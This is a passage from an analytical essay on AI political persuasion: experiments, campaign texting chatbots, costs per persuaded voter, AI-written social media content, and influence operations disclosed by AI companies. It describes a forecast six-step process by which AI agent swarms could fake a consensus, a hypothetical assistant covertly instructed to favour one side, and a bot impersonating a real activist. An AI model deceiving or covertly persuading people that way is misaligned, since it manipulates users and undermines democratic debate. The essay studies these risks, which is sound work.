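With a limit, the uncertainty about fading matters much less, and all three totals are between one and two times the effect of a single conversation. These results depend on the invented limit, and a limit of 60 points would allow much larger totals.

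Repetition might also add nothing to the peak. Later conversations may mainly remind listeners of facts they have forgotten, bringing them back to 12.9 points each time. This would still be useful to a campaign, since a conversation every few weeks would keep people close to that peak until polling day. But people generally remember facts longer after meeting them several times, so *r* could rise with each conversation. Growing trust would raise *d*, while catching the AI in errors would lower it. The formula leaves out what listeners hear from the other side between conversations, which would pull them back toward their original views.

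An experiment could measure how persuasion changes with the number of conversations. Everyone would have eight weekly conversations with an AI, and researchers would randomly assign none, one, two, four or all eight of them to argue for the same policy. The rest would be neutral chats, so that all groups spent equal time with the AI. The persuasive conversations would come last, so that the time since the latest one was the same for everyone who had any. If support for the policy rose 13 points among people who had all eight, that would mean the later conversations only refreshed the first, while a 40-point rise would mean Harari is right about repetition.

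To test trust separately, half the participants could talk with one assistant that remembered them, while the other half talked with what looked like a new chatbot each week. Both would run on the same model. The researchers would then need to question participants again at several later dates, as Sheen did after a single conversation. They should question some participants only at the end, so that answering earlier questions could not influence their final answers.

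The study would need about 4,500 people, 900 in each of its five groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference between two groups. This assumes that answers have a standard deviation of 15 points after allowing for people's starting opinions (16 × (15 / 2)² = 900). Velez and colleagues kept 2,566 of their 3,160 participants through eight weeks, so a study of this size would be expensive but possible.

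## Reaching people outside experiments

A persuader's influence depends on its reach as well as on its skill and the durability of its effects. For a campaign that has to find its own listeners, reach is itself the product of three numbers, so the full calculation has five:

influence = people contacted × share who reply × share who stay × effect per conversation × share of the effect that lasts

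Experiments pay participants, so nearly all of them reply and stay in the conversation. Outside experiments, the share who reply or the share who stay could be tiny, and either would make the total effect tiny too.

Reach also varies much more than persuasiveness. In *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, Tappin (2025) argues that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. AI's lead over human experts fits this pattern, since AI was less than twice as persuasive as professional canvassers in the expert study.

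### Voting intentions

*Persuading Voters Using Human-Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, published in *Nature* in December 2025, provides the most direct evidence on elections. Lin and colleagues randomly assigned people in three countries to talk with a chatbot that supported one of the leading candidates (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). All participants knew they were talking with an AI. David Rand, one of the senior researchers, told AFP how many people changed their answer when asked how they would vote that day (AFP, 2025, *Studies*).

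| Election | Participants | Shift among the other side's voters (points out of 100) | Changed voting intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Over 2,300 | 3.9 towards Harris, 1.5 towards Trump | About 1 in 25 |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | About 10 | About 1 in 10 |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | About 10 | About 1 in 10 |

The American effect may have been smaller because most voters already had firm views of Donald Trump. Rand cautioned that voting intentions are not votes. The American conversations also took place two months before the election, and only a third of their effect remained after one month.

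The shift of 3.9 points was about four times the effect of advertisements that other researchers had tested in 2016 and 2020. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, object that such comparisons are unreliable because the experiments used different participants and settings. They ran a direct test in August 2025. Americans either talked with one of four chatbots, watched a campaign advertisement or watched an unrelated video. The chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points, and the advertisement by 13.5, for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents.

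However, the chatbots had more time to make their case. In the median conversation, the chatbot wrote 614 words, which take a few minutes to read and answer, while the advertisement lasted at most a minute. The advertisement therefore achieved more per minute of attention, which matters because campaigns struggle to get people's attention outside a paid survey.

### From opinion to action

A change of opinion helps a campaign only if people act on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 British adults, on whether AI can get people to act. In conversations lasting about seven minutes, an AI tried to get each person to sign one of several real petitions, on subjects such as facial recognition, child poverty and the voting system, without revealing its aim. To sign, people had to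 open a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

Talking with the AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about a neutral topic. It also led people in the first experiment to give the organisation 8 pence more of their bonus.

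The second experiment compared eight strategies. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but produced the fewest extra signatures, 16.2 points above the control group. Helping people plan when and how they would sign added 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of small commitments added 20.6. The prompt that produced the most signatures described all the strategies and let the model choose, which added 23.7 points.

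Effects on opinion correlated only weakly with effects on signing, at 0.18 across the eight strategies and 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that research measuring only attitudes may give a misleading picture of how AI affects behaviour.

The correlations alone are weak evidence for this. A correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant with eight strategies, and about 0.5 with 15 combinations, so the experiments could easily have missed a moderate relationship. All eight strategies also worked fairly well, which left little variation in signing to explain. The correlations compare strategies, not individuals, so many of the people who signed may also have changed their minds.

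A better reason to separate opinion from action is that the AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but increased signing mainly among those who did. An election campaign could use the second effect to get its supporters to vote. Each extra supporter who votes adds one vote to its lead, while converting an opponent who would have voted anyway adds two.

AI's lead over human persuaders seems to come largely from supplying more facts, which in these results changed opinions but did not produce extra signatures. AI might therefore have a smaller lead, or none, at getting people to act, although Hackenburg and colleagues found that Claude raised more money for Save the Children than professional canvassers did. Nobody has yet compared AI with human persuaders on petitions or turnout.

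### Chatbots in the 2026 midterms

In campaigns for the November 2026 US midterms, some candidates and groups used chatbots to text with voters. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* explains that a person almost always writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. Convos, a company that sells this software, advises clients to have their bots start with one sentence, introduce themselves and ask a question.

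CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that an AI texting system can hold thousands of conversations with voters in a day. It records what they care about and sometimes tries to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, used the system. He called himself "personally pretty against AI" and wanted to block data centres that local people opposed.

In one campaign, 1.7% of targeted voters responded to these texts, and 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, according to the CBS report cited in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026). The table shows what these rates would mean for 100,000 voters if those who stayed were as easy to persuade as the Americans in Lin and colleagues' experiment, and if the changes faded at the same rate.

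| Stage | Rate | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Receive a text | – | 100,000 |
| Reply | 1.7% | 1,700 |
| Stay in the conversation | 10–20% | 170–340 |
| Change their voting intention | 1 in 25 | 7–14 |
| Still changed after a month | One third | 2–5 |

If all 100,000 had talked with the chatbot in a paid experiment, about 4,000 would have changed their intention. The low rates of replying and staying in the conversation cut that number by a factor of about 300 to 600. This reduction matters far more than AI's lead over human persuaders.

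An hour may be too strict a test, because people in the experiments changed their minds in much less time. But even if all 1,700 people who replied were as persuadable as paid participants, only 68 would change their intention. The true figure could also be lower than the one in the table, because some replies are presumably insults or requests to stop, an hour of texting may contain only a few minutes of reading, and the people who stay longest may already be supporters.

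Other campaigns had similar results. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) describes a group that sent texts supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, to more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 (about 0.9%) replied.

Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, another company in this business, gave NPR a higher reply rate of 5–10%, and said 10–20% of those who replied exchanged ten or more texts. Santalucia also said the company had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts. These figures are consistent if a "conversation" means at least ten texts, because Santalucia's percentages would then imply 12,500 to 50,000 conversations. At that rate, 100,000 texts would lead to about 1,000 long conversations, several times more than in the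 table. All these figures come from campaigns or from companies with a product to sell.

Human volunteers who text voters face the same low reply rates, because voters decide whether to answer before the AI has written anything. Once people reply, AI can answer 1,700 of them at once, within seconds, while a campaign would need many volunteers to do the same.

### The cost of persuading a voter

A low reply rate matters less if contacting people is cheap. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for conventional advertising. (Simon, citing the journal version, gives the upper figure as $75.) The estimate uses older models, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were about as persuasive as advertisements.

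The researchers found out what it cost to get someone into a conversation, then divided that cost by 0.05 because about 5 percentage points of the chatbot's effect remained after five weeks.

| How they found people | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 payment to each person | $2.64 | $53 |
| The survey site Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

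Conventional advertising also had an effect of about 5 points after five weeks. But people in a survey watch an advertisement more carefully than people waiting for a YouTube video to start, so the researchers assumed that the real effect would be 1% as large, or 0.05 points. At $50 per 1,000 views, each view costs 5 cents, so persuading one voter would cost $100 ($0.05 / 0.0005).

This comparison depends almost entirely on the 1% figure. Chen and colleagues had asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the survey effect would remain in real life, and 1% was the lowest answer. At the median answer of 14%, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbot options.

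The researchers did not reduce the chatbot's effect in the same way. They assumed its full survey effect even for people who sent it a single message, although the median participant in their experiments sent four. Reducing the chatbot's effect to 14% as well would raise its cost to between about $340 and $530. That reduction is probably too large, since someone who chooses to start a conversation is likely to pay more attention than someone who cannot skip an advertisement. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions favour the chatbot, so their estimate does not show that chatbots are cheaper.

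Newer models would narrow the gap but not close it. In the original experiment, the chatbot raised support for the college fees policy by about 13 points immediately after the conversation. The newer models that Chen, Kalla and Le tested raised it by 20.3 points. If the same share of the effect lasted, the cost per persuaded voter would fall by about a third.

Finding enough people to talk to is harder still. When Chen and colleagues offered the $1 payment, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 (0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages, which matches the reply rate in Wisconsin. Showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce an estimated 57,000 votes. Prolific costs less per vote but has only about 110,000 active US users, enough for 5,500 votes. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and gain about 21,000 votes, even if the real effect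 is only 1% of the survey effect.

At an invented price of 3 cents per text, the texting campaign would cost $3,000 to contact 100,000 people. If it changed 7 to 14 intentions, each change would cost about $220 to $440, or three times as much for a change that lasts a month. With Canadian or Polish voters, who were more persuadable, each change would cost about $90 to $180, before accounting for any fading of the effect.

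### Whether missing effects show a lack of skill

Tadepalli argues that if persuasive AI worked outside experiments, it should already have had visible effects. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms, about 90% of it by Republicans, who lost heavily. Polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, but a late swing caused by AI should have favoured Republicans. The essay also mentions covert influence operations that attracted little attention.

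We can learn almost nothing about chatbots from the election results, because viewers cannot argue with an AI-generated advertisement or ask it for evidence. We also don't know how Republicans would have done without these advertisements, and they might have lost by more.

The polls are no better as evidence, because the effect we would expect from campaign chatbots is far too small for them to detect. In the texting example, 7 to 14 people in 100,000 changed their intention, or about 0.01%, while the polls were wrong by four points. We would expect the same election results whether chatbots were as persuasive as in the laboratory or not persuasive at all.

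Good results for a chatbot's owner can be just as misleading, because the chatbot may have contributed little to them. Taylor won the Wisconsin race easily, but even if one in 25 of the 10,000 people who replied had switched sides, that would be only about 400 people.

Linch also gives more weight to the small visible impact of AI persuasion than to the laboratory results. This fits Linch's broad definition of persuasion, but the small impact is weak evidence about how persuasive AI is once a conversation starts, because few campaigns have used chatbots. Convos told NPR that it had worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and was about halfway to its target of 100 for 2026. Companies also said that their clients prefer not to publicise their use of AI, and a private conversation that changes someone's vote is hard for outsiders to notice.

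Simon's argument that attention is the main obstacle has better support, since reply rates measure it directly.

A campaign could measure its chatbot's real effect by choosing at random which voters to text. American states record who voted, so researchers could compare turnout between voters who were texted and those who were not, and survey both groups about candidate preferences. They would have to include people who never replied, because those who reply are unusual. With only about 1% of people replying, this would take an enormous number of voters. Researchers could use fewer voters by randomising only after someone replies, giving some people a persuasive chatbot and others one that just answers factual questions.

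### Assistants that people already use

All these campaigns had to approach people who had not asked to talk. A company that runs a popular assistant does not have this problem, because its users start the conversations. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, cites a Pew Research Center survey in which about half of American adults said they used chatbots. About 42% of those users, or roughly a fifth of all adults, searched for information with them.

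Some people also use assistants to decide how to vote. Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground's California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026) reports a poll in which 15% of voters planned to use a chatbot to learn about candidates and 62% planned to use Google, which now puts AI-written summaries above its search results. The two groups may overlap. One voter in Baltimore said AI had cut ballot research from about 20 hours to one. A chatbot has far more influence on someone who relies on it this much than a campaign text could have.

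AI assistants use persuasive techniques even when they aren't instructed to persuade. In *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They took questions from Reddit forums on politics, marketing, mental health and simple explanations, and had a model play the user in 15 styles, such as argumentative or emotional. Another model checked the assistants' replies for 40 persuasive techniques.

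It found at least one in 7,654 of the assistants' 7,657 replies (99.96%), compared with 63.4% of 372 popular human comments on the same Reddit posts. The assistants appealed to logic in 68.9% of their replies, about three times as often as people did. People relied more on negative emotions and personal experience.

The 99.96% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the list of techniques includes logical argument, evidence and encouragement, and almost any helpful answer would contain at least one. Long replies also have more room for them. A chatbot can use these techniques without pushing a political agenda, for example when it gives good reasons for seeing a doctor. The researchers also did not measure whether anybody changed their mind. The audit does show that assistants routinely answer with reasons and evidence, which is also how AI changes political opinions most effectively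 in experiments.

Political parties can influence these answers without running a chatbot themselves. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study in which chatbots explained Republican economic policy more coherently than Democratic economic policy. When a party's argument is consistent across its campaign material, official records and press coverage, chatbots are apparently more likely to repeat it clearly. Parties therefore have a reason to write for chatbots as well as voters, although the study did not measure how the chatbots' answers affected readers.

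A company could also instruct its assistant to favour one side. It would have the reach that campaigns lack, but to avoid notice, it would have to persuade discreetly. In Velez and colleagues' eight-week experiment, this kind of persuasion moved opinions by only about 1 point out of 100.

Wide reach could make up for such a small effect. If a covert assistant used by a fifth of American adults moved each of them by 1 point, the average across all adults would move by 0.2 points. In the texting campaign, if 170 to 340 long conversations each had the expert study's effect of 12.9 points, the average across the 100,000 people contacted would move by only 0.02 to 0.04 points. The assistant would therefore move the average in its target population roughly five to nine times as much, even though it would be far less persuasive with each user. This assumes that one company serves all those users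 and that none of them notice and leave.

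## Automated accounts and the quality of democratic debate

One side can dominate a debate by persuading the people in it or by outnumbering them. Outnumbering them makes that side's opinion look like the normal one, even if no one changes their mind.

Suppose 20 neighbours discuss a housing plan on a local forum, 14 in favour and six against. An opponent then adds 24 automated accounts, which use software to write and send their posts, either openly or while posing as people. Now 30 of the 44 accounts in the discussion (68%) oppose the plan, although no neighbour has changed sides. A councillor who reads the forum may conclude that the town is against the housing.

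Few voters reply to campaign chatbots, so the great majority never have a conversation with one. Automated accounts avoid this problem by posting where people are already reading. But a reader may spend only a few seconds on a post, so we can infer little about the effect of such accounts from the large effects of 14-minute conversations.

### How much of the debate AI already writes

The largest recent measurement comes from Pangram, a company that makes software for detecting AI-written text. 404 Media reports that Pangram asked users of its browser extension to share results from the posts they scrolled through. PPC Land reports a sample of 1,002,627 posts of at least 50 words from LinkedIn, Medium, Substack, X and Reddit. Pangram classified 13.8% of the posts, and about a quarter of the long ones, as AI-generated, according to figures quoted in *As social networks fill up with AI slop*.

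AI-generated text is much less common where people argue. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* reports that LinkedIn accounted for a third of the posts but nearly two-thirds of the AI content. On X, close to half of the long articles were AI-generated or AI-assisted, but replies on Reddit were 98% human-written.

People who install an AI detector are not typical users, and the 50-word minimum excludes most quick political replies. An AI-written post may also come from a real person rather than an automated account, such as someone who uses a chatbot to write about a real promotion.

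AI-text detectors make mistakes too. Fortune (2026) reports a Pew Research Center study that found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of 10,000 web pages collected in July 2026, compared with about 2% five years earlier. ChatGPT did not exist then, so most of that 2% was probably false alarms. If the error rate has stayed the same, the true share today is nearer 8%.

Older data also suggest that political discussion contained relatively little AI text. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, analysed long comments from 51 large Reddit forums between 2022 and 2024. They counted a comment as AI-written only if their detector put the probability at 99% or higher. The monthly share in r/politics never exceeded 1.28%, while r/teenagers reached 8.46%. They think people visit discussion forums to express their own views and so have less reason to use AI. Their strict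 method will have missed many AI comments, and the models of that time are now very old.

### Asking Grok

Some automated accounts join debates by invitation. Anyone on X can tag the chatbot Grok in a thread, and it replies there publicly. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected 169,137 such requests from March to May 2025, just after X introduced the feature. About 38% concerned politics, and 79.8% were replies in existing threads.

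People more often asked Grok for information or a judgment than argued with it. They asked for information in 36.6% of requests and for a check on a claim in 17.8%. In another 12.5%, they asked for an opinion, a supporting argument or a ruling on who was right. Grok did not dominate these threads, since its median reply got 44 views and 76.8% of users called on it only once. Use may well have grown since the data were collected.

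### Networks of fake accounts

Fake accounts that pose as citizens are closer to what Harari fears. AI companies can sometimes catch the people who run them, because those people use commercial models to write posts or build software. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used Claude. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes four operations, and its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two Chinese campaigns. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes a fake research institute.

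Both companies rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from One to Six. Category One covers material that stayed within its original community on one platform. Category Three covers material that reached several communities on several platforms, and Category Four includes material that reached mainstream media.

| Operation | What it did | Category | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan politics | Wrote tweets in batches of 50, posing as ordinary citizens | One | Anthropic |
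| US data centres and tariffs | Posted comments from China, some posing as Americans | One | OpenAI |
| Malaysian elections | Ran about 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site | Two | Anthropic |
| French advertising agency | Ran about 70 fake news sites and over 250 commenting accounts | Two | Anthropic |
| Russian fake institute | Promoted a website of mostly copied research | Three (low end) | OpenAI |
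| Russian articles about Africa | Placed a fictitious academic's articles on news sites | Four (low end) | OpenAI |
| Central African Republic | Wrote pro-Russian material for a radio station | Four | Anthropic |

The operations that spread furthest did so through existing media rather than through large numbers of fake accounts. Across its nine cases, Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state broadcasters distributed the material. The French agency's fake news sites ran more than 8,900 articles, in some 20 languages, yet few of those that Anthropic identified drew much visible response.

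In one Russian operation, the operator used a single prompt to generate seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most successful came from an account with more than 600,000 followers and got over 150,000 views, while the least successful came from an account with 827 followers and got 57 views. OpenAI concludes that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI.

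These reports probably understate what such networks can do, because they omit any network that went undetected. The companies also lose track of most material once it leaves their systems, and they stopped some operations before those operations could build an audience. The ratings measure how far material spread, so even a Category Four operation may not have changed anyone's mind.

A small audience can also be enough if the aim is to silence someone. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement described an effort with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The user said operators provoked the dissident Hui Bo into arguing on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI could not confirm the complaints but found that X had restricted Hui's account and that impostors appeared in searches for his name.

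Tadepalli mentions hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting Nvidia sell chips to China, and doubts that they changed anyone's mind. That may be right, but even without persuading anyone, they could have made the position look to a politician or journalist more popular than it was.

### How a swarm could fake a consensus

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) expect fake accounts to become much more capable. Their policy article, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, later appeared in *Science*. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories and pursue shared goals while varying what they write. The agents also adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across platforms.

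From their account, a swarm could fake a consensus like this:

1. Agents map a platform's communities, including what each believes and how its members talk.
2. Each agent builds up a persona by posting about ordinary subjects in a suitable style.
3. Agents introduce the same idea in several communities, with different wording and reasons in each. Software that looks for copied text has little to find.
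4. Other agents like and answer these posts, which may lead the platform to show them to more people.
5. The swarm compares reactions, drops the versions that fail and passes the successful ones to all its agents.
6. Real people see apparently independent users, perhaps from opposing parties, reach the same conclusion. Some adopt it because it seems to be what everyone thinks, and then repeat it themselves.

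Investigators have documented parts of the first four steps. The Malaysian platform used census and electoral data on all 222 parliamentary constituencies, and its accounts went through a warm-up period to look real. The French agency's network rewrote the same news stories with opposite political slants for different audiences. The Malaysian software let its user choose how many artificial views a post should get, and one request was for a million views on the prime minister's account.

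The last two steps are mainly forecasts. Human propagandists already test their messages, but Schroeder and colleagues imagine software running millions of small tests with almost no supervision. None of the operations above provides evidence that real people adopted a view because fake accounts made it look popular.

These operations were also less autonomous than the swarms in the forecast. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes swarms from human-led campaigns that use generative AI, and most of the reported cases look like human-led campaigns. In Kenya, a person supplied the topics, talking points and hashtags, and Claude turned them into posts. A Bangladeshi operation ran with much less supervision, but its program produced fixed batches of 15 headlines and three false stories instead of adapting to readers.

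Faking a consensus would do harm even if every fake post were polite and accurate, because a crowd's judgement depends on its members thinking independently. Suppose 101 people answer a yes-or-no question and each has a 60% chance of being right. If they decide independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all copy one account that is also right 60% of the time, that falls to 60%. A swarm could push people towards this kind of copying while making them think that everyone had decided independently.

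Research on earlier propaganda suggests caution about the size of the danger. Schroeder and colleagues cite research on Russian accounts on Twitter during the 2016 US election, which found that 1% of users saw 70% of the material and that it had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They think AI removes some of the limits on such campaigns, but they describe the resulting harms as conditional. Much will depend on whether platforms keep rewarding posts that attract a quick reaction.

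### Speakers with nothing at stake

Fake accounts might make debate worse even if they persuade few people. Someone who argues for a new road may have to live beside it, and will lose face if a neighbour catches them lying. They may also reconsider after hearing a good objection. A bot doesn't have to live with the outcome or lose face for lying. If its owner instructs it never to change sides, only the person arguing with it can come away with a better view.

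But onlookers can still learn from such an argument, and they may even be more receptive if they think a machine is making it. Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* describes four experiments in which Lu, Tormala and Duhachek gave people a message opposing their views. Everyone in each experiment read the same text, but the researchers told some readers that an AI had written it. Those readers were more open to the argument, more willing to share it and less hostile to the other side.

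The researchers attribute this to people seeing AI as well informed, less biased and not trying to persuade them. If they are right, propagandists would benefit when people wrongly believe the same of their bots. The experiments tested prepared messages, so they do not show how people respond to a bot that keeps arguing and never concedes.

The objection is strongest when people do not know they are talking to a machine. Anthropic describes an operation, linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group, that had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist. The AI then held live political conversations with the activist's contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI. They had reason to expect a person whom they could persuade and later hold responsible.

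### More claims than anyone can check

In the expert study, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. If a fact-checker needed ten minutes for each, checking one conversation would take more than six hours. In a private chat, only the person talking to the AI sees the claims.

Public corrections are slow as well. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts on X that users had asked Grok about. Community Notes, X's system for volunteers to write and rate corrections, displayed a note on only 3.3% of these posts, typically 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok.

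AI can also speed up fact-checking. Grok's median response time was 59 seconds, and it gave about 30 answers for every post with a displayed note. But only 30.4% of its answers named a source or gave a link, and Bobek and colleagues cite a study in which Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers about 54% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a correct answer with 44 views will reach few of the people who saw a false post with 150,000 views.

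Hackenburg and colleagues instead argue that AI should be compared with whatever it replaces, since much existing political advocacy is selective or misleading. If a chatbot replaces a dishonest leaflet, voters may end up better informed.

An AI with a lower error rate than a human debater can still make more false claims if it makes many more claims overall. Suppose 10% of an AI's 37 claims are false, compared with 20% of a human debater's three. (Both percentages are invented.) The AI's listener hears nearly four false claims on average, while the debater's hears fewer than one. The AI's listener also hears many more true claims. Whether this listener is better off depends on which claims they remember and which ones matter to their decision.

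### Who owns the best persuader

Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways persuasive AI could concentrate power. If access is unequal, the advantage goes to whoever can afford the best system. In the expert study, a campaign with AI would have had a lead of 5.9 points per listener over one with professional canvassers, at least immediately after the conversation. If both campaigns use the same AI, that lead disappears, but the company that supplies it gains power because it can decide which positions the model will argue for and how well.

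ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. The campaign apparently went ahead without ChatGPT's help, and the user's reports mention Chinese models that the operators ran on their own machines. Refusals therefore do little to restrain a government that can use other models. They could do more to restrain a small group that depends on one commercial chatbot.

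Optimists reply that cheap AI gives small charities and local activists advocacy that only rich organisations could afford before. AI clearly lowers the cost of producing material. One person ran the Bangladeshi operation and generated at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories, and a campaigner could produce honest material just as cheaply.

But the Russian tweets suggest that making text easy to produce does not give anyone an audience. A tenants' group with 827 followers could publish text as good as a national party's and still get 57 views. AI is more likely to help the group serve people who already come to it, for example by answering a tenant's questions at midnight. Organisations that have followers or can buy advertising probably keep their advantage in reaching the public.

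### Doubting that other people are real

Schroeder and colleagues also worry that once people know fake accounts are common, they may stop trusting strangers, accuse real people of being bots, and move to private groups or fall silent. Those who stay may rely on follower counts and verification badges, which favour celebrities and politicians over ordinary citizens. Some propagandists might welcome being exposed, because exposure spreads the same distrust.

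The loss of trust and the move to private groups are mostly forecasts, although Schroeder and colleagues think both have begun. The Zurich experiment on Reddit points to the opposite problem, too little suspicion, since its researchers reported that no user had suspected their AI accounts.

False accusations could become common even where bots are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 Reddit replies are AI-written, in line with Pangram's figure, and a reader suspects 70% of the AI replies and 10% of the human ones. The reader will suspect 14 AI replies and 98 human ones, so seven out of eight suspicions will be wrong. The reader's percentages are invented, but when nearly all replies are human, even a small error rate can make most suspicions wrong.

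Distrust could have some good effects. Schroeder and colleagues note that people may turn to professional journalism and other accountable sources, and that private groups can offer better conversation. However, members of such groups may meet fewer people who disagree with them. Platforms also have a financial reason to act before users leave, though fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in advertising.

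### Better information and common ground

AI might also improve debate directly. If it persuades by supplying facts, people could learn more from it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite Luettgau and colleagues (2026), who found that conversational AI increased political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet, but not more so. Hackenburg and colleagues add that a rapid stream of claims could leave people unable to tell what matters most.

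An AI can also help people agree without taking a side itself. Tessler and colleagues (2024) tested this with 5,734 participants in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Members of small groups wrote their opinions on a political question. The AI drafted possible group statements, predicted how each member would rank them and chose one with broad support. The members criticised the statement, and the AI revised it.

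Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and rated them as clearer and less biased. Group members' views often moved closer together afterwards. The researchers got similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly whose members resembled the British population.

A mediator still has some power because it chooses the wording that people are asked to accept, and people can agree on an unwise policy. The method also needs real people who are willing to take part. If it were open to anonymous accounts, a swarm of them could submit hundreds of opinions and shift the supposed common ground.

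### When both sides use AI

If opposing campaigns have equally persuasive AIs, their effects might cancel out, depending partly on who talks with which AI. Suppose one voter supports a policy at 30 out of 100 and another at 70. If each talks with an AI from the other side and moves ten points, they end at 40 and 60. If each talks with an AI from their own side, they may end at 20 and 80. The average is 50 in both cases, but the gap between the voters shrinks from 40 points to 20 in the first and grows to 60 in the second.

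The second case is plausible because people may prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. Stanford University reports that in separate experiments by Willer and colleagues, AI-written messages most strongly affected people who already supported the policy. In the expert study, the AI advantage was larger among people who initially disagreed, but listeners could not choose which side to hear.

Opposing chatbots may not have equal effects either. In Lin and colleagues' American experiment, the chatbot for Kamala Harris moved Trump supporters 3.9 points towards her, while the one for Donald Trump moved Harris supporters 1.5 points towards him. If equal numbers of both groups had talked with the opposing chatbot, the average across both groups would have moved 1.2 points towards Harris.

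On questions with a correct answer, hearing both sides can help people find it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two AIs defend different answers to questions about a text that the human judges could not read. The judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. However, they heard both sides together and could concentrate on one question, whereas a voter may hear the two AIs months apart, or hear only one. Many political disputes also depend on values and have no correct answer in this sense.

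Rival swarms would distort a debate even if they were the same size. If each side added 100 accounts to the housing discussion, the neighbours would write only 9% of the opinions on the page. Their 14 to 6 majority would appear as 114 to 106, and a town that mostly wanted the housing would look almost evenly split.

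## Measures against machine persuasion and how well they work

Most tested countermeasures inform listeners that they are dealing with an AI or that it is meant to change their minds. Researchers have done much less testing of measures that would slow the AI down, keep automated accounts out of forums, or restrict the companies that build and use persuasive AI.

### Labels that identify an AI

If AI persuades people partly because they mistake it for a human, labeling its arguments as AI-written should make them less persuasive. Some early studies suggested that it does. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI rather than a human. But an argument can seem weak to readers and still change their opinions.

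Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, measured opinions directly. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read a GPT-4o message supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The message was credited to an expert AI model, credited to a human policy expert, or left unlabeled. Support rose by 9.7 points on average, and the AI label changed this by only 0.1 points compared with no label (margin of error about ±1.8 points). About 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it. However, calling the model an "expert" may have offset any distrust of AI.

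A plainer label worked no better in live conversation. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked with GPT-5.6 Terra, which argued for one of 60 policies from the levers study. Support rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with the label "AI-generated" on a card before the chat and a banner during it.

The label probably failed because participants already knew they were talking with an AI. At least 98% of participants in every group, including the unlabelled one, said afterwards that they had talked with an AI chatbot. The experiment therefore does not show what effect a label would have on a forum where readers assume everyone is human.

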